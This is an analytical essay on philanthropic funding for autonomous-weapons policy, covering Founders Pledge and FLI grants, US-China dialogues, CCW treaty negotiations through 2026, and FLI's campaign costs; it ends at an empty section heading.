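The distance rule could reduce mistaken attacks even if it made captains quicker to fire. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that two attacking Chinese drones and 100 harmless ones come close to American warships without warning in a tense month. If captains fire on one in 50 of the harmless drones, they make two dangerous mistakes that month. Now suppose that an agreed distance keeps 95 of the harmless drones away. Two of the seven drones that still come close are attacking, instead of two of 102, so captains will be quicker to fire. But even if they fire on one in ten of the harmless drones that still come close, they will average one mistake every two months.

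CNAS included remotely piloted drones in the project because they differ from autonomous ones only in software, which a rival can't check from a distance. Many will probably also have some autonomy in case an enemy jams their signals. Including them avoids the problem of defining an autonomous weapon, which a ban would face, but it also means that the measures don't specifically address machines that choose their own targets.

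The CNAS paper also found gaps in existing rules. In 2014 and 2015, the US and China signed memoranda on encounters between their forces. The 2014 memorandum defines a "military vessel" partly through the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, whose definition of a warship assumes a crew. Uncrewed boats therefore seem to fall outside the memorandum's definition. Rewording a definition is much less ambitious than negotiating a treaty, and a few officials could probably agree on it if their governments wanted them to.

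One participant thought people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems that day than on all previous days combined, and the note-taker agreed. This suggests the topic was very neglected, though both had chosen to attend. According to the notes, the exercise also revealed several ways to improve the paper. But an exercise in Washington can't show how Chinese commanders would behave.

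These measures have weaknesses too. An attacker can keep the agreed distance until the last moment, and a side that keeps a promise to shoot second may lose lives if the other side breaks the same promise. A hotline is useful only if someone answers, and Founders Pledge has itself recommended a 2024 explainer on why the crisis hotline between the US and China doesn't work. Confidence-building measures also don't protect a crowd that a government or a terrorist group attacks on purpose, because such an attack doesn't result from a misunderstanding.

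### What Founders Pledge paid for

The table lists grants for dialogues and for work on military AI, drawn from Founders Pledge's account of the workshop, its *2025 Impact Report* and the web page of its *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*.

| Date | Recipient or project | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | CNAS | Rules for encounters between uncrewed systems | $100,000, plus $100,000 from a fund run by Effektiv Spenden, a German charity adviser |
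| September 2023 | Pacific Forum | US-China dialogues on nuclear weapons | $200,000, from outside donors whom Founders Pledge advised |
| 2025 | INHR | US-China dialogues on advanced AI, and on AI and biosecurity | $200,000 |
| 2025 | Pacific Forum | A new dialogue between US, Russian and Chinese experts on nuclear weapons and strategy | $250,000 |
| 2025 | CNAS | A dialogue on AI governance between the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | $250,000 |
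| 2025 | Institute for Security and Technology | Planning for US-China dialogues on AGI | $140,000 |
| 2025 | Brookings and Hoover | Briefings for officials on the results of US-China AI dialogues | $50,000 |
| October 2026 | Asilomar Dialogues, with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and UNIDIR | Annual talks, working groups in Geneva and exercises on AI and nuclear weapons | $100,000 |

Founders Pledge reports that it also coordinated a $300,000 grant to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, partly for dialogues on extreme risks from frontier AI. Founders Pledge also helped pay for INHR's earlier dialogues and the Berkeley lab's work on military AI.

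The CNAS grant of 2023 is the only one in the table that plainly concerns autonomous weapons. The fund made ten grants in 2025, worth about $1.7 million, and none of their descriptions mentions these weapons. The largest, $400,000, was for research on how to end a nuclear war. Ruhl's first rule allows this, because he cared more about the wars that autonomous weapons might cause than about the weapons themselves. But even a funder that had called autonomous weapons neglected went on to spend most of its money on nuclear war and advanced AI.

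Lack of money doesn't explain the choice. The fund had $7.5 million in December 2025, about twice what it had ever granted. But most of its donations had arrived that year, so the balance is poor evidence of a shortage of good projects.

### The forecasts, and the credit for the Biden-Xi statement

In 2026, Matt Lerner, head of research at Founders Pledge, reviewed the 2022 report. It had predicted a race to the bottom on safety and a trend toward dangerously fast battlefield decisions, and Founders Pledge thinks this "may already have come true" in the American war with Iran. Lerner also mentions the US military's Autonomous Warfare Command, set up in April 2026, as a sign that autonomous weapons are here to stay.

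The prediction about speed looks accurate. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises a Guardian article reporting that the US struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of that war and aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If 100 officers shared the work, each would have six minutes per decision. But this evidence concerns software that helps people find targets, not weapons that attack by themselves. It is also weak evidence about the larger danger in Ruhl's report, that such speed leads to war between nuclear powers.

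Lerner's more ambitious claim is about diplomacy. Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear launches in November 2024, and according to Lerner the same position entered US law a few weeks later. He writes that Founders Pledge is "proud to have funded" the US-China AI dialogues that preceded these steps, and then calls the commitment "the product of years of patient, often boring work". Readers will probably infer that the dialogues helped bring about the commitment, which is harder to show than that they came first.

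The 2025 grants came too late to have contributed to the statement. Pacific Forum's nuclear dialogues were early enough, but outside donors, not the fund that Lerner credits, paid for that grant. The best candidate is INHR, whose dialogues between American, Chinese and other experts appear in Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*. With help from the fund, INHR also briefed policymakers at a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, two months before the statement, but those briefings were about AI and biological risks.

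Lerner doesn't name an official who took the idea from a dialogue, or a proposal that reappeared in the statement. The US had already promised, in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on using nuclear weapons, so what was new in 2024 was mainly that China agreed. Backchannels could well have helped with that, since they let American experts explain to Chinese experts why the question mattered. But officials from the two countries had also met to discuss AI that May, and might have reached the same wording without the backchannels.

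Suppose, generously, that all the backchannel work raised the chance of the agreement by ten percentage points, and that Founders Pledge paid for a tenth of that work. Its money would then account for one percentage point. That could still be a good use of a few hundred thousand dollars if the agreement made nuclear war even slightly less likely. But few governments seem to have wanted to automate launches, and neither side can check whether the other keeps its promise.

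Two years later, Xi and Donald Trump reached a wider understanding when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to involve humans in any military decision that AI makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI should "not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more vaguely that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the understanding will work in practice.

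This is the kind of talk between two key states that Ruhl recommended, and it covers far more than nuclear launches. But it is so loose that a drone attack on a single vehicle might not count as a "major" action. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, American delegates in Geneva mentioned the Shenzhen talks that week but were still reluctant to accept a binding treaty. A campaigner could fairly worry that a promise between two presidents gives their governments an excuse to avoid stricter rules.

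### The case for a treaty without the big powers

Campaigners know that the US and Russia may never sign, but they argue that a treaty can change the behaviour of states that stay outside it. Once most countries agree that a weapon is unacceptable, banks and manufacturers become wary of it, and governments that still use it have to defend themselves to allies and voters. Over time, even states that never joined may buy less of it and use it less often.

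The usual precedents are the bans on landmines and on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. In both cases, states in the CCW could not agree on a ban, so a willing group negotiated one elsewhere. Canada began the landmine process in October 1996, and governments signed the treaty in December 1997. Norway began the cluster munitions process in February 2007, and states adopted a text in May 2008. The major military powers stayed out of both treaties, but the stigma seems to have had some effect on them. Textron, the last American company making cluster bombs, stopped in 2016 after orders fell and the weapons became politically awkward.

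The same precedents show that stigma weakens when a country feels threatened. The US sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all on or near Russia's border, decided to leave the landmine treaty. Armed drones are more important to the war in Ukraine than landmines were to most armies in 1997, which supports Bogosian's prediction that agreement would get harder. Campaigners can reply that this is why they want a treaty soon, before armies come to depend on autonomous weapons.

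How much a treaty without the big powers would achieve depends on the harm in question. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the states willing to join would cause a fifth of the civilian deaths from autonomous weapons, and that the treaty cuts those deaths by nine tenths, or 18% of the total. If stigma also cuts the deaths caused by other states by a tenth, that removes another 8%, for 26% in all. But nearly all the risk of war between the US, China and Russia comes from states outside the treaty, so the treaty would cut that risk by about 10% if stigma worked as well there, and hardly at all if it didn't.

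Much of the disagreement between Ruhl and the campaigners comes from this difference in what they want to prevent. An incidents agreement between the US and China could lower the risk of a great-power war without protecting civilians elsewhere. A treaty among 100 countries might keep these weapons out of many armies and much of the export market without making the South China Sea any safer. Effective altruists who care mainly about extinction therefore have much more reason to side with Ruhl than people who care most about civilians in smaller wars.

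### What states have agreed to so far

Support for a treaty looks smaller when governments have to commit to more. The General Assembly's resolution of December 2025 got 164 votes. The following October, 163 states approved another in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and the ICRC describes that one as a call to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews. Such votes commit a government to little. By November 2025, only 46 states had said they were ready to start negotiations on the draft text from the CCW's expert group.

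Before the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed launching negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The Guardian reported that they wanted a binding treaty within a year. Most of the CCW's members backed binding rules, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough.

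Russia did the most to stop it. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* describes how Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and how negotiators then argued overnight about a handful of words. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while the Americans were looking for a statement that everyone could accept. The US had suggested taking five years to settle the mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster-munitions treaty, answered that states can negotiate a whole treaty in 15 months, which is how long Norway's process took.

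Resistance extended beyond Russia and the US. The Guardian reported that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, while China and Iran expressed support for a new protocol or were willing to consider one. China's position is encouraging for the campaign, though a government risks little by sounding open to a rule it expects Russia to block.

The conference ended on 21 November with the two-year mandate for the experts "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. A diplomat whose country had wanted new law told Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Max Tegmark of FLI complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year".

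Ruhl's judgment that a binding ban was not the most tractable remedy has held up well so far. CCW states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing on any binding rule. The CCW last banned a weapon, blinding lasers, in 1995. But the failure to agree on autonomous weapons is better evidence against the CCW's consensus rule than against treaties in general. The CCW also failed to ban landmines in 1996, and a treaty banning them followed 14 months after Canada took the issue outside the CCW.

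Confidence-building measures, the alternative to a treaty, have not achieved much more. The US and China now have a statement on nuclear launches and a loosely worded understanding on military AI, but they don't appear to have signed an agreement on incidents between uncrewed systems, which the 2023 grant to CNAS was meant to explore. This may be partly because donors have spent so little on this work. The measures may also look tractable partly because they require so little of governments. A state that agrees only to what it would have done anyway doesn't reduce the risk much, and an outside donor will find it hard to tell when that has happened.

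The two approaches could move closer together over the next two years. If the expert group can agree only on a non-binding instrument, that instrument could still include notifications, shared test standards or rules for encounters at sea, and so resemble the measures Ruhl wanted. But Russia could block even that, since the group works by consensus. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to leave the framework. A treaty negotiated outside it could be binding and could be finished quickly, but the US and Russia would almost certainly not join at first.

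## What did FLI and its funders pay for between 2015 and 2022?

Until 2021 FLI spent most of its money on AI safety research, and only one of the 37 grants it announced in 2015 was entirely about autonomous weapons. It had been calling for a ban on these weapons for seven years when Ruhl advised donors in 2022 not to pay for one. FLI's campaign got a lot of attention but seems to have cost little.

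### Musk's gift and the 2015 grants

Elon Musk promised FLI $10 million in January 2015, soon after its conference in Puerto Rico, for research on keeping AI beneficial. About 300 researchers applied, asking for a total of $105 million, and FLI announced 37 winners on 1 July. According to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the winners were to share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy. FLI kept the remaining $4 million for whichever areas proved most promising.

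FLI had to spend Musk's money evenly over three years, which was almost impossible if it funded any project that lasted only one or two. Open Philanthropy said its $1,186,000 contribution removed this problem and paid for proposals that FLI would very probably have had to reject.

The list of winners in Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) includes an amount for each. The amounts add up to $6,704,830, although FLI put the total at $7.1 million in the same report and at $6.5 million in its later *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Three of the grants had some connection with autonomous weapons:

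| Recipient | Amount | Share of the round | Connection with weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heather Roff, University of Denver | $136,918 | 2.0% | Entirely about human control of autonomous weapons |
| Wendell Wallach, Yale | $180,000 | 2.7% | Workshops on autonomous machines, with weapons as one example among several |
| Peter Asaro, The New School | $116,974 | 1.7% | Legal liability for harm done by AI and robots; Asaro also campaigned against autonomous weapons |

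The fairest estimate of the share that went to weapons is 2%. Including all of Wallach's grant raises it to 4.7%, and including Asaro's as well raises it to 6.5%, but most of the money in those two grants paid for work on other subjects. Nick Bostrom received $1.5 million for a centre on AI policy at Oxford and Cambridge, 11 times as much as Roff.

The 2% share for weapons research could mean that the panel turned down good projects or that it received hardly any proposals on weapons. Outsiders can't tell which, because Open Philanthropy, which attended the final panel meeting, could not publish the rejected proposals.

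FLI's next round of grants shows its priorities more clearly. In December 2017 it opened a second competition, limited to AGI safety problems, on the grounds that research on nearer-term safety was now more firmly established. In 2018 it awarded $2 million of Musk's money to ten teams. Tegmark wrote in FLI's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) that the possibility of AGI outperforming people within decades was the most controversial topic and "ultimately most important". So although FLI campaigned against autonomous weapons, when it gave out research money it ranked the two problems much as Open Philanthropy did.

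### What Roff's grant produced

Roff studied "meaningful human control", a phrase that governments and campaigners were already using in Geneva without agreeing on its meaning. She worked with Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that helped found Stop Killer Robots. According to Article 36's *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control*, they planned to build a dataset of existing and emerging semi-autonomous weapons, bring engineers, lawyers and diplomats together, and share the results with states.

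They had something for the diplomats within a year. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the CCW meeting that April, started from two premises:

1. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all.
2. A person who presses a "fire" button because a computer tells them to, without understanding the situation, doesn't have real control.

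The second premise matters more because it rules out control in name only, such as an official who clicks "confirm" every time. One of Aguirre's readers later worried about this kind of control.

Roff had also compiled the database by November 2016, according to *Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview. In December, during the CCW's Review Conference, she released another paper, which Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* summarises. She argued that if the laws of war require humans to decide who is a legitimate target and how much harm to civilians is acceptable, armies can use autonomous weapons only within serious limits.

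That seems a good return on $136,918, but it is hard to say what difference the papers made to governments. States had already made meaningful human control a key part of their statements in April 2015, before Roff received the money. The December 2016 conference set up a formal group of experts, but there is no evidence that Roff's work persuaded it to.

Another project in the same round used the same phrase for a different purpose. Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, received $50,000 to study AI systems that do what a human operator would have done if asked. He wrote that meaningful human control could make AI safe, but would become more limiting and expensive as AI grew more capable. Generals face the same problem when a human decision slows a weapon down. This slightly supports Aguirre's claim that the two subjects overlap, though Christiano was not working on weapons.

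### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy knew that its 2015 grant would support a round that included weapons research, and it listed the control of autonomous weapons among the subjects of the winning proposals. The amount it gave to that subject can be estimated in two ways. Open Philanthropy supplied about 18% of the round, and 18% of Roff's grant is roughly $24,000. But it believed that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding cut-off before it contributed. If Roff's was one of them, Open Philanthropy's money in effect paid for all of it; otherwise, it paid for none of it.

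Open Philanthropy reviewed the results in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). It considered 13 projects either particularly likely to help the field grow or promising enough that it might have funded them itself. It thought it probably would not have funded the six policy and strategy projects directly, but it had looked at them only briefly and had low confidence in this judgment. It did not name projects, to avoid damaging anyone's reputation. Roff's could well have been among the six, but so could Asaro's on liability or a Stanford study of taxes in an automated economy. Even if hers was, this would show a lack of interest in policy and strategy projects generally rather than in weapons.

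The effective-altruist community was small, and its members knew many of the people involved. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) discloses friendships, former jobs and a shared house that linked GiveWell staff to applicants. Daniel Dewey, who helped FLI run the competition, later took charge of Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk. Open Philanthropy counted eight grants to people or organisations within effective altruism. None of this makes the choices wrong, but people already worried about AGI were better placed to hear about the money than disarmament campaigners were.

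After 2015 Open Philanthropy made five more grants to FLI, worth $726,000 in all:

| Year | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $100,000 | General support for a year that included a news site, a nuclear weapons campaign, and AI conferences and travel |
| 2017 | $100,000 | Mainly to run a call for technical research on AI risk |
| 2018 | $250,000 over two years | General support |
| 2019 | $100,000 | General support |
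| 2020 | $176,000 | General support |

None of these grants was specifically for autonomous weapons. But a charity can spend general support more or less as it likes, and even a grant for one project frees money for others. The 2020 grant equaled more than a third of FLI's income that year. FLI launched its dedicated campaign on autonomous weapons that August, so Open Philanthropy probably helped to support the campaigners without having chosen their cause.

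Open Philanthropy's opinion of FLI's nuclear campaign may be the best clue to what it would have thought of the autonomous weapons campaign. Its *Future of Life Institute — General Support*, from March 2016, describes FLI's plan to persuade universities and cities not to invest in companies that make nuclear weapons. The campaign was to cost about $100,000, nearly half of it for student organisers. Open Philanthropy thought FLI was trying to make nuclear weapons more shameful in the hope that governments would then want fewer of them, and it guessed that the link between the two was weak. It gave the money anyway, partly to learn whether FLI could succeed outside AI.

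FLI's campaign against autonomous weapons also relied on stigma, and FLI used the word "stigmatizing" for both. A sceptic about one would probably have had doubts about the other. But no army in 2016 depended on autonomous weapons the way nuclear powers depended on their arsenals, and FLI had much more influence with AI researchers than with nuclear strategists. Open Philanthropy's doubts about nuclear weapons therefore apply only partly to autonomous ones.

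### The letters

In July 2015, FLI published its first open letter against autonomous weapons, which called for a ban on offensive ones. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia, worked on the letter with FLI and presented it at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) lists Stephen Hawking, Noam Chomsky, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, among the signatories. By the end of the year, more than 22,000 people had signed, including over 3,000 AI and robotics researchers.

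The letter showed that many of the people who could have built these weapons didn't want anyone to build them, and it made headlines around the world. CCW states had already met twice on the subject, so the letter didn't start the diplomacy.

Some of FLI's money came from effective altruists. FLI thanked Musk and Open Philanthropy for the research grants, Tallinn for the Puerto Rico conference, and four other donors for helping to make everything else possible. One of the four, Matt Wage, is well known among effective altruists for taking a job in finance so that he could give away much of his salary. Nothing suggests that he or the others gave specifically to oppose autonomous weapons.

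Walsh organised the second letter, which FLI supported, in August 2017. It was addressed to the CCW, and over 130 leaders of AI companies in 26 countries signed it, including Musk and DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Researchers had already spoken against the weapons, and this letter added opposition from businesses that could have profited from them. The CCW's experts met that November as planned, but the letter doesn't seem to have changed what any major power was willing to accept.

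### "Slaughterbots" and its sequel

FLI made the seven-minute film "Slaughterbots" with Russell in 2017. Russell appears at the end to warn that the technology in the film already exists in basic form. He presented it in Geneva that November at an event that Stop Killer Robots hosted alongside the CCW meeting.

By early 2018, FLI said, the film had received about 60 million views across platforms, and journalists had published about 100 articles on it. FLI also reported that more than 200,000 people visited its new website, autonomousweapons.org, in the first six weeks. Some platforms count a view after a few seconds, but even if only one viewer in ten watched to the end, about six million people saw the whole film, on a subject that few of them had probably thought about before.

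The film was also cheap. FLI spent about $2 million in 2017, and 26% of that, or about half a million dollars, went to outreach and education of all kinds. Unless FLI paid for part of the film in another year or someone else helped pay for it, it cost at most that much, which is less than one cent per view.

Public attention didn't produce a treaty. Tegmark wrote in Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) that the CCW's effort to limit lethal autonomous weapons had "collapsed", in the same sentence as the end of the Iran nuclear deal. "Collapsed" was too strong, because the expert group continued to meet, but it suggests that he didn't think the film had persuaded governments.

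FLI released a sequel, "Slaughterbots – if human: kill()", in late 2021, shortly before the CCW's next Review Conference, where states again failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. FLI's published totals don't list the sequel's cost separately.

In 2017, FLI used much the same methods against nuclear weapons as it did against autonomous weapons. More than 3,700 scientists signed a letter supporting a UN ban on nuclear weapons, and FLI showed delegates a five-minute video. That July, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty. FLI can't claim much of the credit, since the General Assembly had voted to begin negotiations months before FLI joined the campaign. The main difference seems to have been the forum, since the nuclear talks could end in a vote, while any government could block a decision at the CCW. However, the countries that have nuclear weapons stayed out of the ban.

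### The 2018 pledge

In July 2018 Tegmark announced a pledge at another AI conference, in Stockholm. Its signatories promised not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support anyone else who did. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, counted over 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals at the launch. By the end of the year, over 240 organisations and nearly 3,200 individuals had signed, according to Future of Life Institute's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018).

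The pledge covered weapons that identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. It excluded drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons, such as missile defences. These exclusions made it easier to sign, but they also meant a company could keep the pledge and still sell a great deal of military AI, including software that recommends targets to human operators.

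The pledge went further than the letters because signatories made a commitment about their own conduct instead of only asking governments to act. FLI called it the first concrete action that AI leaders had taken against these weapons. But Conn mentioned no way of checking or enforcing it, and some signatories gave up little by signing. Clearpath Robotics, for example, had already opposed lethal autonomous weapons for years. A company turning down a contract because of the pledge would be stronger evidence that it had an effect, but FLI's 2018 announcements contain no such case.

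Companies can also drop such promises. Google, which owns DeepMind, promised in its June 2018 AI principles not to develop AI for weapons, and removed that promise in February 2025. FLI's pledge is a separate document, but it depends just as much on company leaders choosing to keep it.

In August 2018 California's legislature endorsed the 23 principles that FLI had developed at its 2017 Asilomar conference, including the one against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. No member voted against the resolution, but it is not binding.

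Ordinary lobbying may have had a more direct effect on governments than FLI's pledge. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021) lists the pledge among the events of July 2018. It also reports that Belgium's parliament adopted a resolution supporting a prohibition that month, after campaigners in Brussels had pressed for one. This is the coalition's account of its own success, but a treaty campaign has to change the positions of states that take part in the CCW, and Belgium is one of them.

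### How much did the campaign cost?

Nobody outside FLI can say exactly what it and its funders paid for, because its tax filings don't separate work on weapons from everything else. The table takes total spending from *Future Of Life Institute*, a summary of those filings by the news organisation ProPublica, and adds information from FLI's own reports.

| Year | Total spending | What can be said about weapons work |
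|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.7 million | All outreach came to about $87,000, apart from research grants |
| 2016 | $2.7 million | Not itemised |
| 2017 | $2.0 million | All outreach and education came to about $0.5 million, including "Slaughterbots" |
| 2018 | $3.0 million | Not itemised |
| 2019 | $1.3 million | Not itemised |
| 2020 | $0.5 million | Not itemised; FLI launched its dedicated campaign in August |
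| 2021 | $16.1 million | Not itemised; FLI released the sequel |
| 2022 | $379.0 million | FLI's own programmes cost $5.1 million, and grants to other charities $372.7 million |

The first row doesn't match FLI's annual report, which gives 2015 spending as $2.9 million, probably because some of the researchers were paid directly by a donor-advised fund (an account at another charity that FLI's grants came from). The two sources agree for 2017.

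FLI spent $11.1 million from 2015 to 2020, according to its filings. The two rounds of research grants were worth about $8.7 million, which leaves roughly $2.4 million for everything else. If the donor-advised fund paid the missing $1.2 million of 2015 itself, the remainder is nearer $3.6 million, and it could be higher if FLI paid part of the second round after 2020. The remainder also paid for conferences, the nuclear campaign, awards and the news site, so FLI's campaigning against autonomous weapons probably cost less than $2 million over the six years, and perhaps much less.

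This also leaves out unpaid work. FLI began as an almost entirely volunteer organisation, and its filings list no salaries before 2021. In 2016 Open Philanthropy described a two-person communications staff who would cost $150,000 a year, so FLI must have paid some people under another heading. But Tegmark, Russell, Walsh and the celebrities who signed the letters gave their time and their names. Another charity could not have bought these for half a million dollars, so a campaigner who wants to copy FLI's success with publicity may need more.

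Vitalik Buterin's gift in 2021 made FLI's finances so much larger that its totals from then on are useless as an upper limit on its weapons spending. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 financial statement* lists $5.1 million for FLI's own programmes in 2022, which is the most it can have spent on its own weapons work that year. The real figure must be a good deal smaller, since that sum also paid for AI policy and other programmes. FLI could also have funded weapons work through grants to other charities.

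### Did FLI pay Stop Killer Robots?

FLI and Stop Killer Robots worked together. Besides the event in Geneva, FLI interviewed Mary Wareham, the coalition's coordinator, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 for the podcast it advertised in its *July 2018 Newsletter* (2018). FLI's weapons website also directed visitors to the organisations campaigning for a ban.

Money is harder to trace. The best documented link to the coalition is Roff's grant, because her partner in the project, Article 36, was a member. The $136,918 went to her university, first Denver and then Arizona State, and how much of it reached Article 36 is not public. Asaro's grant is a weaker link because, although he was vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, another coalition member, his money went to The New School for research on liability.

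The totals in FLI's tax filings don't identify who received its grants, so they can't confirm or rule out a payment to Stop Killer Robots. The best place to check would be the schedules attached to the full filings, particularly those for 2021 and 2022, when FLI suddenly had hundreds of millions of dollars.

Other effective-altruist grants for work on autonomous weapons are just as hard to identify from their titles. Open Philanthropy titled its 2015 grant to FLI "Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction", which doesn't indicate that the money went into a funding round that included a project on weapons. Founders Pledge's $100,000 grant to CNAS for rules on uncrewed systems was clearly relevant, but it came in 2023.

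Open Philanthropy spent far more on the wider subject of AI and national security. In 2019 it gave $55 million, 400 times as much as Roff received, to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which advises American policymakers and has studied military AI among many other things. A funder could therefore care a lot about how armies would use AI and still give almost nothing to the campaign for a ban.

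## Did support fade after 2022?

FLI's work on autonomous weapons seems to have held steady or grown after 2022, and other effective-altruist funders had given very little to begin with. But total spending on AI risk rose so quickly that the share going to weapons almost certainly fell. Support therefore seems to have faded as a share of spending but not in dollars. FLI doesn't publish what it spends on weapons work, so the amounts can only be estimated from staff lists, grant lists and total spending.

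### What Buterin's gift was worth

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) cryptocurrency that InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, values at $665.8 million. FLI doesn't seem to give its own figure, but its *Finances* calls him "our largest donor by far" and the gift "major". The closest official figure is in FLI's tax filing for 2021, which according to ProPublica reports $670.5 million in contributions from all donors. If both numbers are right, everyone else gave less than $5 million that year. FLI's total income in 2020 was about $482,000.

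The gift lost value before FLI could spend it. FLI reported losses of $124 million in 2021 and $90 million in 2022 from selling assets, presumably mostly cryptocurrency. Together, these losses equal nearly a third of the gift's headline figure.

In 2022, FLI granted $372.7 million to other charities, but most of it probably went to separate bodies that hold the money for FLI and pay it out over time. FLI ended that year with only $11.6 million in net assets, yet it spent $16.3 million in 2023, $17.4 million in 2024 and $46.2 million in 2025, and it says its endowment covered nearly all of this. Its 2024 tax filing shows $21.1 million in contributions, although FLI says it raised only about $85,000 from donors. ProPublica's summary doesn't name the recipients of the 2022 grants, so where the money went is an inference from these figures.

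In any case, FLI had enough money after 2021 to pay for a large campaign against autonomous weapons if it wanted one.

### What FLI did each year

The table draws on FLI's tax filings, annual reports and later announcements. The staff column counts people with autonomous weapons or military AI in their job title, out of all the staff FLI lists except its board.

| Year | Total spending | Weapons staff | Weapons work |
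|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $16.1 million | No figure | Sequel to "Slaughterbots" |
| 2022 | $379.0 million, including about $4.4 million on FLI's own activities | 1 of 19 | A $170,000 grant partly about weapons |
| 2023 | $16.3 million | 1 of 21 | Advice to Costa Rica on a regional conference |
| 2024 | $17.4 million | 1 of 22 | Conferences in Freetown and Vienna, a guide for diplomats, a newsletter and a database; a $1.5 million grant partly about weapons |
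| 2025 | $46.2 million | No figure | Not itemised |
| 2026 | No figure yet | No figure | A call for laws on human control; a forum for ministers in New York |

The full annual reports of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) show the least work on autonomous weapons in 2022. The policy section of the *2022 Annual Report* (2023) covers the EU's AI Act, an American bill on catastrophic risks and a US framework for managing AI risk, but not autonomous weapons. FLI did employ Anna Hehir as its programme manager for these weapons, and it gave $170,000 to a University of Southern California programme that advises screenwriters, partly so that they would learn about the risks of nuclear and autonomous weapons.

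Work picked up in 2023. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *2023 Annual Report* (2025) describes intensive advice to the Costa Rican government, which hosted a conference where Latin American states agreed to support a treaty. FLI says this "triggered" similar conferences in Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, and the Philippines. FLI is assessing its own influence here, and those governments may have had other reasons to hold the conferences. Still, helping a government organise a conference is more direct than publishing an open letter.

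The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported that its efforts on autonomous weapons "expanded significantly" in 2024 (*2024 Annual Report*, 2026). It took part in a conference in Sierra Leone, where West African states reached a common position in favour of a treaty and discussed armed groups in the Sahel acquiring these weapons. Later the same month it went to Vienna, where Austria hosted representatives of 144 states. FLI valued the Vienna meeting because delegates could discuss genocide and the collapse of deterrence, which it thought the CCW's framework was too narrow to cover. Hehir was now Head of Military AI, and a colleague led its work on AI and national security.

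That year FLI also made its largest identifiable grant related to weapons, $1.5 million to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (FAS, 2024) lists four subjects for the 18-month project: nuclear weapons, biology, cyber security, and "autonomy and lethality". If FAS divided the money equally, $375,000 went to military autonomy, nearly three times what Roff received in 2015. But the grant pays for research and advice to policymakers, and FAS might not use it to argue for a treaty.

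The staff lists allow a rough estimate of FLI's own spending on autonomous weapons. Excluding grants, FLI spent about $230,000 per staff member in 2022, $300,000 in 2023 and $410,000 in 2024. If Hehir's work cost about as much as the average colleague's, FLI spent a few hundred thousand dollars a year on autonomous weapons. That is similar to, or somewhat more than, what it spent from 2015 to 2020, which was probably less than $2 million in total, or at most about $330,000 a year. The estimate leaves out help from other staff, and it can't show a change in priorities because it assumes an average cost, but it makes a steep fall before 2025 look unlikely.

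The year 2025 is harder to judge because FLI's accounts list spending by type (grants, staff, media and so on), not by subject. FLI more than doubled its total spending that year. Grants rose from $8.4 million to $26.7 million, and media and outreach rose from about $1.9 million, according to FLI's unaudited breakdown for 2024, to $5.8 million. Unless spending on weapons work also more than doubled, that work's share of FLI's budget fell.

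### The Pentagon dispute

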